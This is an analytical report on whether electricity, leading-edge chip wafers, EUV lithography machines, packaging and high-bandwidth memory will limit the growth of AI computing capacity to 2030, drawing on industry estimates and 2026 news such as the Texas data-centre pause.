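| Generator | Cost per kilowatt, installed | Lead time | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine derived from a jet engine | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months, from 12 for small units | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial gas turbine | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months, less if used | Short |
| Piston engine | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to about 10 months for larger types |

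An order placed at the end of 2026 would therefore produce power by the end of 2029 in nearly all cases if lead times did not lengthen further, but they were lengthening for every type when Pandey and colleagues wrote. Air-pollution permits can add a year or more, even in Texas, and permitting had already delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites Oracle was developing for OpenAI. When Tennessee could not issue permits quickly enough, xAI put a power plant across the state line in Mississippi.

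An off-grid power plant usually produces more expensive electricity than the grid, and it has to match the grid's reliability. The American grid was available 99.93 per cent of the time over ten years. An off-grid site needs spare machines to come close to that, and small machines need a lot of maintenance. A 2 GW plant built from 5 MW engines would have about 500 of them, and if each needed a minor service every 2,000 hours, staff would do more than 2,000 services a year.

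### Why buyers pay so much for power

AI companies accept these costs because the chips cost far more than the plant that powers them. EPRI calculated that $371 billion would buy about 10 GW of AI data centres, including roughly $200 billion for five million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is $37 billion per gigawatt, of which $20 billion is for chips. A gas plant at $1,500 per kilowatt costs $1.5 billion per gigawatt, about a thirteenth as much as the chips. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel thinks buyers could pay up to $3,500 per kilowatt, at which point the chips would still cost nearly six times as much as the plant.

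A plant that works without the grid needs more capacity than the computers draw, to cover cooling, losses and machines under repair. If it needs 50 per cent more, the cheap plant costs $2.25 billion per gigawatt of computers and the expensive one costs $5.25 billion. The extra $3 billion adds about 8 per cent to the cost of the whole project. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI cloud earns revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt each year, so opening three or four months earlier would bring in about $3 billion. Not all of that revenue is profit, but the owner has already paid for most of the chips, which lose value while idle.

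Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running an AI chip. Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who co-wrote the study of on-site power, puts the full cost of an H100 over five years at $1.40 an hour. He says this would rise to about $1.50 if the price of power doubled, which implies that electricity is about 7 per cent of the cost. Some AI labs have signed contracts of two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour. On these figures, the price of power could rise to about eleven times its current level before the full cost of an H100 reached the highest price those labs pay.

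The ratio means that AI companies can outbid nearly anyone for an existing generator, and that manufacturers have good reason to make more. But a high bid cannot make a factory produce faster when it has already sold its output until 2029. Patel describes traders who reserved turbines before the rush and now charge a premium for them.

### Using less at the peak and spreading the load

The grid is short of capacity for only a few hours a year, so a data centre could connect sooner if its operator agreed to stop drawing power in those hours. A 1 GW site with annual revenue of $11 billion would lose about $63 million by shutting down completely for 50 hours a year, compared with $5.5 billion from a six-month delay. Instead of shutting down, it could run on batteries or its backup generators. A US Department of Energy report cited by EPRI found that operators can move inference between sites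 as grid conditions change, with little effect on users when a quick response is not essential.

Patel suggests doing the same for the whole country with large batteries and gas plants that run only at peak demand. He estimates that this would free 20 per cent of the American grid, which he puts at about a terawatt, making room for 200 GW of data centres. That seems too high, because a terawatt is closer to the country's generating capacity than to its consumption, and the capacity includes wind and solar plants that cannot run on demand. A fifth of average consumption would be about 90 GW. Patel grants that the regulation would be difficult, and a data centre would still need a power line with spare capacity. But even 90 GW is nearly twice what EPRI expected American AI to need.

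Dividing a training run among several sites also lets each site use a smaller grid connection. Google trained Gemini 1.5 in data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly built clusters whose parts are 15 to 50 miles apart. Dividing a run helps more when the sites are in different regions, because two sites 15 miles apart may have separate substations but share a utility and depend on the same congested lines. The run still needs the same total power, so dividing it makes connections easier to find but does not relieve any shortage of generating capacity.

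### Power or chips first

Many analysts expect electricity to limit AI computing power before anything else does. CSIS, a policy research institute in Washington, calls access to advanced chips a secondary concern for data-centre developers, because hyperscalers cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already own. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Goldman Sachs that the strained American grid could severely constrain the industry's growth. By contrast, it reported that a visiting analyst in China found that people there treated energy supply as a solved problem. One reason for the difference, according to Anthropic, is that for years the American energy system did not need to grow quickly.

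Patel thinks the United States can supply electricity fast enough, at a price. Only three companies make the largest turbines, and a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in the interview suggests they could make about 60 GW of gas turbines a year for all customers. But SemiAnalysis also tracks the orders of 16 manufacturers of gas-fired equipment, including makers of ship engines, lorry engines and fuel cells. Patel expects several of these technologies, and solar panels with batteries, to supply tens of gigawatts each by the end of the decade and hundreds together. About half of the new data-centre capacity would then have its own power. He argues mainly that more firms can enter because the supply chains are much simpler than those for chips. For example, a company that makes diesel engines for a shrinking car industry can convert its factory to make power equipment, which isn't possible for EUV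 machines.

The orders are weaker evidence than they look, because buyers who apply to several utilities for one data centre may also reserve more generators than they will use. Patel himself describes traders holding turbines for resale, which also suggests that orders overstate planned use. His forecast for 2026 may also have been too high. He expected the United States to add about 20 GW of IT capacity during the year, whereas the rough estimates given earlier imply that the whole world added about 15 GW of total capacity in eleven months, though those estimates could easily be off by several gigawatts.

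A shortage of either chips or powered sites would raise rents for chips already running, so rising rents don't show which is scarcer. Orders further up the supply chain are better evidence. If power were the tighter limit for the industry as a whole, finished chips would pile up and buyers would have less reason to order more, but memory makers had sold all they could produce in 2026. Some hyperscalers may well have chips waiting for power in particular places, as CSIS claims, even while the industry as a whole is short of chips. Patel himself expects chips to limit total computing power until 2030.

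This favours the view that the United States can add power about as fast as the industry can get chips, provided that companies order generators two or three years ahead and governments let them run. Patel was also confident about government approval. He thought permits were a challenge, but that a developer could avoid much of the red tape by going to Texas.

### The Texas pause

By June 2026, large users had asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, for 438 GW, almost 90 per cent of it for data centres. Walton (2026) reported in *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* that regulators had approved a new process for studying projects in groups, beginning with one called Batch Zero. By August the requests had reached 474 GW, more than five times the record demand set in July.

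On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to connect, and a halt to new connections until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) lists what developers had to disclose, including their financing, ownership, water use and plans to generate their own power. Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, reports that only 28 of 377 data-centre companies had answered an earlier request for information about water and power.

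ERCOT postponed Batch Zero and also stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. The postponement affects sites that would open years from now, but the halt in approvals can delay sites that are nearly finished. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or projects that relied entirely on their own generators.

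For a time, even data centres planning to generate their own power could be held up. On 21 September Abbott told Texas's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. The regulator issues the air-pollution permits that gas generators need. It resumed permitting data centres in mid-November, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX received an air permit for a $24 billion data centre soon afterwards.

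The grid pause outlasted the permit pause. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners planned to discuss the findings a week later. In September, ERCOT had provisionally placed projects with 66.4 GW in its top tier and 127.9 GW in a second tier, and excluded 302.2 GW from Batch Zero, which showed how much of the queue was speculative. Even the top tier amounts to nearly three quarters of the state's record demand. A contract that the commission's staff proposed in November would make large users pay the full cost of their connection facilities and a minimum bill based on the power they reserve, which should discourage applications from developers without firm plans.

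Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027. She had promised to keep data-centre approvals on hold until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Developers may face restrictions elsewhere too. New York imposed a year-long halt in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. In September the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

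A moratorium of six months or a year would cost developers a good deal of revenue, but most of the delayed sites could still open before the end of 2030. Moratoriums lasting several years in the largest markets would be more serious than the wait for turbines, because developers cannot shorten them by paying more for equipment.

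## Can enough AI chips be made and packaged?

According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes an AI chip's dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages them about eight weeks before. Packaging ran short in late 2024, and wafers ran short in 2026.

### Why wafers and packaging differ

Making logic wafers is harder than packaging chips. A wafer on TSMC's 3 nm process (the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measured size) goes through thousands of steps and about 70 rounds of patterning. The factory takes two to three years to build, and some of its machines have long waiting lists. Packaging is simpler and has more possible suppliers. TSMC has passed some of the work to specialist firms such as ASE and Amkor, and Intel offers a rival method, EMIB, that Google and Amazon have begun to use for their chips.

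Packaging capacity can therefore grow quickly. Until it does, AI companies can't get much more packaging by displacing other buyers, because there are hardly any. They can get more wafers this way, by taking them from phone and PC makers.

Designers compete for wafers less on price than on how early and firmly they order. Patel says that TSMC has not been raising its prices, and that Nvidia got its large allocation by ordering earlier than Google or Amazon, on terms that did not let it cancel. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC was sold out and could offer perhaps 5 to 10 per cent extra for 2026. Patel pieced this together from supply-chain data and calls it his own narrative. If he is right, a company that notices a shortage late may be unable to get more wafers by paying more, even when other industries hold most of the capacity.

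### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

Neither TSMC nor its customers publish how many wafers go into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the number. It first estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon ship, using company accounts and analysts' reports, then uses each chip's specifications to calculate how many wafers were needed. To take invented figures, if a company ships a million chips with two dies each, 60 dies fit on a wafer and 80% of them work, it needed 2,000,000 / (60 × 0.8), or about 42,000 wafers. Nvidia and AMD also hold stocks of parts and unsold chips, so Epoch AI adds an allowance for changes in their inventories.

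Epoch AI estimates the total supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm processes by an estimated price per wafer, then scaling up because TSMC has about 90 per cent of the market. This gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the chips of 2025. It estimates packaging capacity by drawing a straight line between trade estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year, which gives 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Many of the inputs are uncertain, including the prices, the share of dies that work and the time between manufacture and shipment. Epoch AI therefore repeats the calculation with randomly drawn values, as in its forecast of training runs, and reports the median with a 90 per cent interval.

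The four designers' share of leading-edge wafers is 11 per cent, or 12 per cent in another version of the data. Their share of packaging was close to 100 per cent in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity within a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the designers' share fell to 80 to 85 per cent. By then high-bandwidth memory had become the bottleneck, as the designers moved to chips that carry much more of it.

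Epoch AI's packaging figure is good evidence of a shortage because it is a share of capacity, so it would have been much lower if TSMC's packaging lines had been half empty. Its memory figure is a share of sales by value, which would be high even in a glut because AI companies are almost the only buyers. The evidence for a memory shortage comes instead from suppliers that have sold everything they can make.

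The low share of wafers is an average over several processes, and in 2026 nearly all of the designers moved to the same one.

### The shortage at 3 nm

According to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), TSMC had sold 3 nm wafers since 2023, mostly for Apple's phones and computers and for processors from Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all came to depend on them, as did the ordinary processors and network switches in the same racks. Chiam and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, estimated in March that AI would take just under 60 per cent of 3 nm output in 2026. In their model, that share rises to 86 per cent in 2027.

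These percentages are not comparable with Epoch AI's 11 or 12 per cent, which covers 5 nm wafers as well and counts only the AI chips themselves. They show how quickly AI can run out of other customers to displace. If AI already takes 86 per cent, displacing all phones and PCs would raise its supply by only about a sixth.

TSMC was slow to add factories. Its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after demand for AI chips surged. By 2026 it had run out of cleanroom, the dust-free floor space where the machines stand, and Chiam and colleagues expected it to fall short of demand for two more years. Meanwhile, it has increased output from its existing factories. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some process steps to other sites. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports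 that TSMC is also converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work. The 3 nm share of its revenue rose from 25 to 33 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2026.

Phones were the most likely source of extra wafers, because expensive memory was raising phone prices and reducing sales. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the year's 437,000 phone wafers, or about 109,000, would be enough for about 0.7 million more Rubin chips. At Patel's ratio of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt of Rubin systems, that would supply about 2 GW of data centres. The world added roughly 15 GW in the first eleven months of 2026, so even a severe cut to phone production would have made only a modest difference, and the extra chips would also have needed memory.

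TSMC told investors in January 2026 that the supply of its wafers, more than electricity, was the main bottleneck for AI, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Its response will take effect mostly from 2027. In October it announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, which is due to begin volume production in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*. Its second Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. Both dates are early enough for chips from these factories to reach data centres before the end of 2030. By then AI chips will be moving to TSMC's 2 nm process, where AI companies will again take over capacity that TSMC first built for phones.

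### A ceiling set by EUV machines

More factories will help only if they have enough EUV machines. Each one fires a laser at droplets of tin, which give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct the light onto a mask, a stencil of the circuit, and then onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine exposes the wafer one 26 by 33 millimetre rectangle at a time, and covering the whole surface counts as one pass. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 passes, and older lithography machines print its other layers.

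Patel argues that the supply of these machines will become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. In his estimate, a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. The 3 nm wafers alone need 1.1 million passes, and the rest bring the total to about 2 million. He assumes that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so the number of machines needed to supply a gigawatt each year is

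$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 8{,}760 \times 0.9} \approx 3.4$$

which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 machines. ASML would add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade, for a total of about 700. If every one of them worked on AI, they could supply 700 / 3.5 = 200 GW of new AI systems a year.

ASML's statements support Patel's figure for the number of machines. In July, ASML (2026) reported capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to add 30 per cent for 2027, bringing capacity to about 85, and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. It sold 17 in the third quarter, in line with the figure for 2026. If production then stayed at 110 a year after 2028, the total would reach about 755 by the end of 2030, somewhat above Patel's figure.

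Not all of those machines could contribute to chips finished in 2030. ASML takes each one apart for shipping, and rebuilding and testing it at the customer's factory takes many months. Wafers that pass through a machine late in the year also won't become finished chips until the following year. The roughly 645 machines delivered by the end of 2029 are a better basis for a 2030 estimate, and at 3.5 machines per gigawatt they would support about 184 GW.

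The assumed speed is much less certain. ASML rates its latest model at 260 wafers an hour and expects to reach about 330 by 2031, according to the automated summary in MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Machines run below their rated speed when a layer needs a longer exposure, and many in use are older and slower. Even so, 75 wafers an hour looks low for 2030, and Patel says he left out speed improvements for simplicity. Chipmakers are already paying to make their machines faster. ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose 28 per cent in the first half of 2026, which ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2026* (2026) attributes partly to customers wanting more wafers from the machines they have.

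With Patel's 700 machines, the ceiling changes as follows with average speed and with the share of the machines' time that goes to AI.

| Wafers per hour | 25% for AI | 50% for AI | 75% for AI | All for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 GW | 100 GW | 150 GW | 200 GW |
| 100 | 67 GW | 133 GW | 200 GW | 267 GW |
| 150 | 100 GW | 200 GW | 300 GW | 400 GW |

The lowest figure, 50 GW a year, is close to the gigawatt a week that Sam Altman wants for OpenAI alone by 2030.

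AI seems to use about a fifth of EUV capacity today, near the left of the table. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the EUV machines already in place could supply 70 to 85 GW a year, and the world is adding about 16 GW. That share is hard to reconcile with Patel's claim that phone and PC makers have no more capacity to give up, though he may be right about the 3 nm process. Many EUV machines make memory chips, run other processes or belong to Samsung and Intel, and chipmakers could turn more of them to AI over four years.

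AI may well reach the ceiling within those four years. If annual power additions grow about 1.8-fold each year, the rate worked out earlier, they would rise from 16 GW in 2026 to about 168 GW in 2030. At Patel's speed, AI would then need 84 per cent of the machines and would have to displace most other users of advanced chips. At 150 wafers an hour, it would need 42 per cent.

### How many wafers does a gigawatt need?

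The ceiling also depends on Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers at 3 nm per gigawatt, which he does not break down. It is consistent with the calculation by Chiam and colleagues, who get 0.7 million Rubins from 109,000 wafers. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would yield about 350,000 chips, and a gigawatt would provide 2.9 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the equipment, which is plausible. But Patel's figure and the calculation both come from SemiAnalysis, so they are not independent.

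Epoch AI's data suggest a lower figure of 22,000 to 31,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, compared with Patel's 61,000 for 3 nm and 5 nm together. This estimate divides the wafers used for 2025's chips by the gigawatts added that year. The four designers' 12 per cent share of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers comes to about 400,000. The stock of AI chips at the start of 2025 was equivalent to 6.7 million H100s. If they had all been H100s drawing 700 watts, with the factor of 2.5 for everything around the chip, they would have needed about 12 GW. The total at the end of the year was 30 GW, so the industry added roughly 18 GW, or 13 GW without cooling and losses.

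Some of the difference is because Epoch AI leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips in each rack. Rubin also uses a newer process than most of the chips sold in 2025. But each Rubin chip draws more power, so a gigawatt should need fewer chips and therefore fewer wafers. If logic needed half of what Patel estimates, and his figure for memory were right, a gigawatt would take about 1.4 million passes and 2.4 machines, and the ceiling for 700 machines would rise from 200 GW to about 290 GW.

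The ceiling of 200 GW a year is therefore too precise, and most of the errors that can be checked make it too low. The limit could still be between 100 and 200 GW a year if half of the machines keep making chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Because new chips keep doing more computation per watt, adding the same number of gigawatts each year would still add more compute each time.

### Going back to older factories

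If EUV machines run short, chipmakers could make more AI chips on older processes that need few of them or none. Patel's interviewer suggests that TSMC may have about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and the newer B100 does a little over three times as many. Part of that gain came from better design, which engineers could also apply to 7 nm chips.

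Patel replies that a single chip's operations per second are a poor guide, because large models run on many chips at once. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. An old process fits less computing onto each chip, so more of the data has to cross the slower links. He says that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can serve some models about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper chips, though they perform only two or three times as many operations per second.

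This example supports his case less than it appears to, because Hopper and Blackwell are made with nearly the same manufacturing process, so the gain must have come from chip design, networking and software. Patel accepts that designers could achieve some of that gain at 7 nm, and he thinks older factories might return to AI work if compute became valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power use. How much capacity they could add by 2030 is uncertain. China already makes AI chips this way, using older lithography machines from ASML. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines of its own by 2030, but not to be making many of them.

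### How a packaging forecast went wrong

Forecasts of chip supply have been badly wrong within two years. For example, *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) revisits an industry forecast from August 2023 that put CoWoS packaging capacity at about 15,000 wafers a month. That forecast can be compared with Epoch AI's later estimates of the capacity TSMC built, which are based on trade sources.

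| | Forecast of August 2023, wafers a month | TSMC at year-end, wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15,000 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 20,000–25,000 (second half) | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 25,000–30,000 | 65,000–75,000 |

The forecast had the right starting point but was too low by a factor of two to three for the end of 2025. If the forecasters meant the average for 2025, TSMC's capacity of about 54,000 wafers a month was still roughly twice what they expected. Their figure also covered the whole industry, while Epoch AI's covers only TSMC. Bajarin reports a larger error, of 2.7 to 3.2 times, but he compares the forecast with a January 2025 projection of more than 80,000, which TSMC does not seem to have reached. Epoch AI's August 2024 report was closer, because the expansion plans it cited would have led to about 53,000 by the end of 2025.

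The same forecasters saw little chance that packaging would remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. Capacity grew far more than they predicted, but packaging was still the main bottleneck in early 2025 because demand had grown even faster. According to Bajarin, TSMC still described packaging as tight in July 2026. Chiam and colleagues thought that the shortage was easing and that TSMC was sizing its packaging lines to match its 3 nm output, since extra packaging would be useless without wafers. In October, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC had promised to provide enough packaging for its customers.

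Patel's forecast of EUV machines already shows a similar but smaller error. In March 2026 he predicted that even very aggressive expansion would take ASML only a little beyond 100 machines a year by the end of the decade. Four months later ASML was studying a capacity of 110 for 2028. But EUV production is unlikely to grow as fast as packaging, which expanded nearly fivefold in two years. ASML's plans amount to 1.7-fold growth between 2026 and 2028. Each machine uses about 18 special mirrors from the German company Zeiss, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people make them. New staff need long training, and many of ASML's thousands of other suppliers would have to expand too.

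### Why TSMC and ASML expand cautiously

TSMC has to decide now how many wafers it will be able to make in 2030. If demand is lower than expected, it still has to pay for the factories. C. C. Wei, its chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and 3DTested quoted him as saying that doing so carelessly would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and their customers.

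TSMC risks less by building too little than by building too much. Its customers have few alternatives for their most advanced chips, so most customers it turns away will wait. But a long shortage gives them a reason to try Samsung or Intel, and in October Wei said he did not intend to leave business to others. By then, TSMC had raised its planned 2026 spending to between $60 billion and $64 billion and had nearly 20 factories under construction or planned.

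ASML also has limited reason to risk expanding. The 3.5 machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel puts the cost of the whole gigawatt at around $50 billion. ASML could charge far more, since nobody else makes these machines, but Patel says it has never raised its prices by more than the machines improved. Most of the profit from an additional machine therefore goes to companies further down the supply chain. If ASML and its suppliers expanded and orders then stopped, as has happened to chip equipment makers in past downturns, they would bear much of the loss.

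Each company in the supply chain cautiously plans for a little less than its customer asks for, so the shortfall grows along the chain. If four companies in a row each built 90 per cent of what the next one wanted, the first would build enough for only 66 per cent of final demand. Patel thinks some suppliers build as little as half, because they do not believe the AI companies' forecasts.

Binding orders reduce this problem by moving the risk to the buyer. Nvidia has about $90 billion of long-term contracts with its suppliers, according to Patel. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that chipmakers are building faster because they have secured long-term commitments from their own customers and have concluded that demand will exceed supply until at least the end of 2028. Some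 chipmakers now want to reserve ASML machines for 2030, and ASML is considering a larger expansion.

Such commitments help only while suppliers believe the buyer can pay. According to Patel, OpenAI spent about four months unable to sign new deals for computing capacity because the companies it approached thought it lacked the money. They became willing again after it raised $110 billion.

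## Will memory run short before logic chips do?

Memory ran short first, in 2025. In 2026 AI companies could not get all the high-bandwidth memory or all the 3 nm wafers they wanted. Diverting memory wafers from other buyers gives AI companies less memory than those buyers lose, because a wafer yields only a third or a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as ordinary memory.

### Why AI chips need it

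A language model reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time. Reading is mostly arithmetic, because the chip uses each number it fetches from memory for many tokens at once. To write each token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters again, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that memory limits writing more than arithmetic does.

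Llama 3 70B's parameters, for example, take up 140 GB at 16-bit precision, and a conversation of 128,000 tokens would add a cache of 43 GB. The chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for many users, but each user has a separate cache. Ten such conversations would need about 430 GB of cache, about three times as much memory as the parameters.

Speed depends on how much data can cross the edge of the chip, where the memory connects. Dylan Patel compares what fits along about 13 millimetres of edge. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data lines that each carry about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of 2.5 terabytes a second. DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, would have 64 or 128 lines in the same space and carry at most 128 gigabytes a second. A chip with eight HBM4 stacks could read Llama's parameters about 145 times a second and so write about 145 tokens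 a second for a single user, compared with about seven if it used DDR5.

Both kinds of memory are DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. To make HBM, the manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM die, fills them with copper, grinds the die thin and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die that controls the flow of data. The holes and extra wiring take up space that could hold data, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 99 per cent chance of being sound, 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work and 89 per cent of twelve-layer ones. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio will approach four with HBM4.

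### What an AI chip takes from phones

Nvidia's H200 carries 141 GB of HBM, while the later B300 and Rubin carry 288 GB. If HBM takes four times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, the HBM in one Rubin uses as much area as 1,150 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for about 95 iPhones with 12 GB each. Each pair of Rubins also shares a processor with 1,536 GB of ordinary memory, three times as much as in the previous generation, which adds the memory of 64 more phones per Rubin.

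Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 per cent cut in shipments of consumer devices would free nearly 28 billion gigabits of DRAM in 2026, equal to almost 80 per cent of the year's demand for HBM. The comparison flatters the remedy. Turned into HBM, the same wafers would yield only 7 to 9 billion gigabits, or 20 to 26 per cent of demand. Their figures also imply that HBM is about 9 per cent of all DRAM by bits but roughly a quarter by wafer area, and that consumer devices take about 28 per cent of the bits. If people stopped buying phones and PCs altogether, HBM output could roughly double, once. (Patel says that consumer devices take more than half of memory, which would leave more to displace, but he may be counting flash storage too.)

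AI demand is already displacing consumer demand for memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that phone and PC shipments fell about 20 per cent. Micron closed its consumer brand, Crucial, and Apple raised the prices of its Macs and iPads. Cheap phones are the most affected because memory makes up more of their cost and their makers have thinner margins. Patel's analysts saw Xiaomi and Oppo halve their low-end and mid-range volumes.

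### How short is it?

Spending by the four big US chip designers on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component cost rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two thirds by the end of 2025. The designers were also putting more memory in each chip, so these increases alone don't prove a shortage.

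Prices in 2026 are better evidence. In the third quarter, worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 per cent from a year earlier, while the number of bits shipped rose only about 4 per cent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported by TechRadar. The average price per bit must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold, yet makers supplied little more memory. The bit count somewhat understates their response, because each wafer they switch to HBM yields fewer bits.

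Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected the leading makers to supply 30 to 50 per cent less DRAM for two or three quarters. That is hard to reconcile with 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, which reported in December that shipments were still growing. Perhaps the cuts apply only to buyers without long-term contracts.

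The price rise gave makers an incentive to favour ordinary memory over HBM, because they had agreed HBM prices for 2026 in advance while ordinary DRAM prices kept climbing. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, had predicted in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) that DDR5 would become more profitable than the HBM of the time. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* reported that by June 2026 TrendForce thought makers could switch wafers back to ordinary memory if a buyer refused a higher HBM price.

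AI companies therefore have to pay more for HBM just to keep the wafers they have. Han (2026) reported in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that HBM prices could more than double in 2027. TrendForce forecasts that HBM4 will sell for $3 to $5.50 per gigabit that year, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Even those prices may be too low to shift many more wafers to HBM. DRAM averaged $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter, so HBM would have to sell for $5.70 to $7.60 per gigabit to bring in as much revenue per wafer as DRAM at that price.

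AI companies can afford expensive memory more easily than phone makers can. At TrendForce's prices, the memory in a Rubin chip would cost $6,900 to $12,700, while EPRI's figures put the older B200 chip at about $40,000. But memory could absorb much of what the largest buyers spend. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) put DRAM and flash storage at 47 per cent of big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, when total spending would be 50 per cent higher. On those figures, spending on everything else would fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. The 2027 forecast looks high, because TrendForce made it in August and by November expected quarterly price rises to slow to 0 to 5 per cent in the second half of 2027.

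Samsung and SK Hynix planned to increase their combined HBM shipments from 30 billion to 44 billion in 2027, according to MegaObzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*. The article gives the unit as gigabytes, but gigabits fit the estimates of total demand. Shipments would grow 47 per cent, while the computing capacity of chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. To maintain that pace, designers would have to get about 1.7 times as much computation from each gigabyte of memory. Rubin makes this possible, since it has as much memory as the B300 and Patel expects about three times Blackwell's performance. Its successor, Rubin Ultra, is due to have roughly four times as much memory per chip, which would undo much of the gain in computation per gigabyte.

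AI's share of 3 nm wafers is expected to rise from just under 60 per cent to 86 per cent. That alone would give AI about 45 per cent more 3 nm wafers, and TSMC is also adding capacity. Memory therefore looks like the tighter limit in 2027, though the margin is small and depends partly on how quickly designers move from older processes to 3 nm.

### Could AI use less of it?

The simplest substitute would be ordinary DRAM, which gives three or four times as many bits per wafer. Patel objects that the chip would sit idle until data arrived, because each length of chip edge would carry at most a twentieth as much data. Slower answers might be acceptable for agents that work unattended for hours, but Patel estimates that Anthropic could already cut the price of its Opus model by a factor of four or five by running it at half speed, and says it has not done so because customers do not want a slow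 model. His objection is weaker for reading prompts, because arithmetic limits the speed of that work, so designers could give it to separate chips with cheaper memory.

Developers can also build models that need less memory. Storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts their size by three quarters. The cache also shrinks when the parts of a model that attend to earlier text share cached data. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 69 GB in Llama 2 7B, which lacks this sharing, but only 17 GB in the slightly larger Llama 3 8B, which has it. DeepSeek compresses the cache further, to about a tenth of its size under the original method. Patel and Singh describe these as established techniques, so today's demand already reflects much of the saving. Sparse models need more memory relative to computation, because they save arithmetic but must keep all their parameters in memory. Developers may also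 use any memory they save to support longer conversations.

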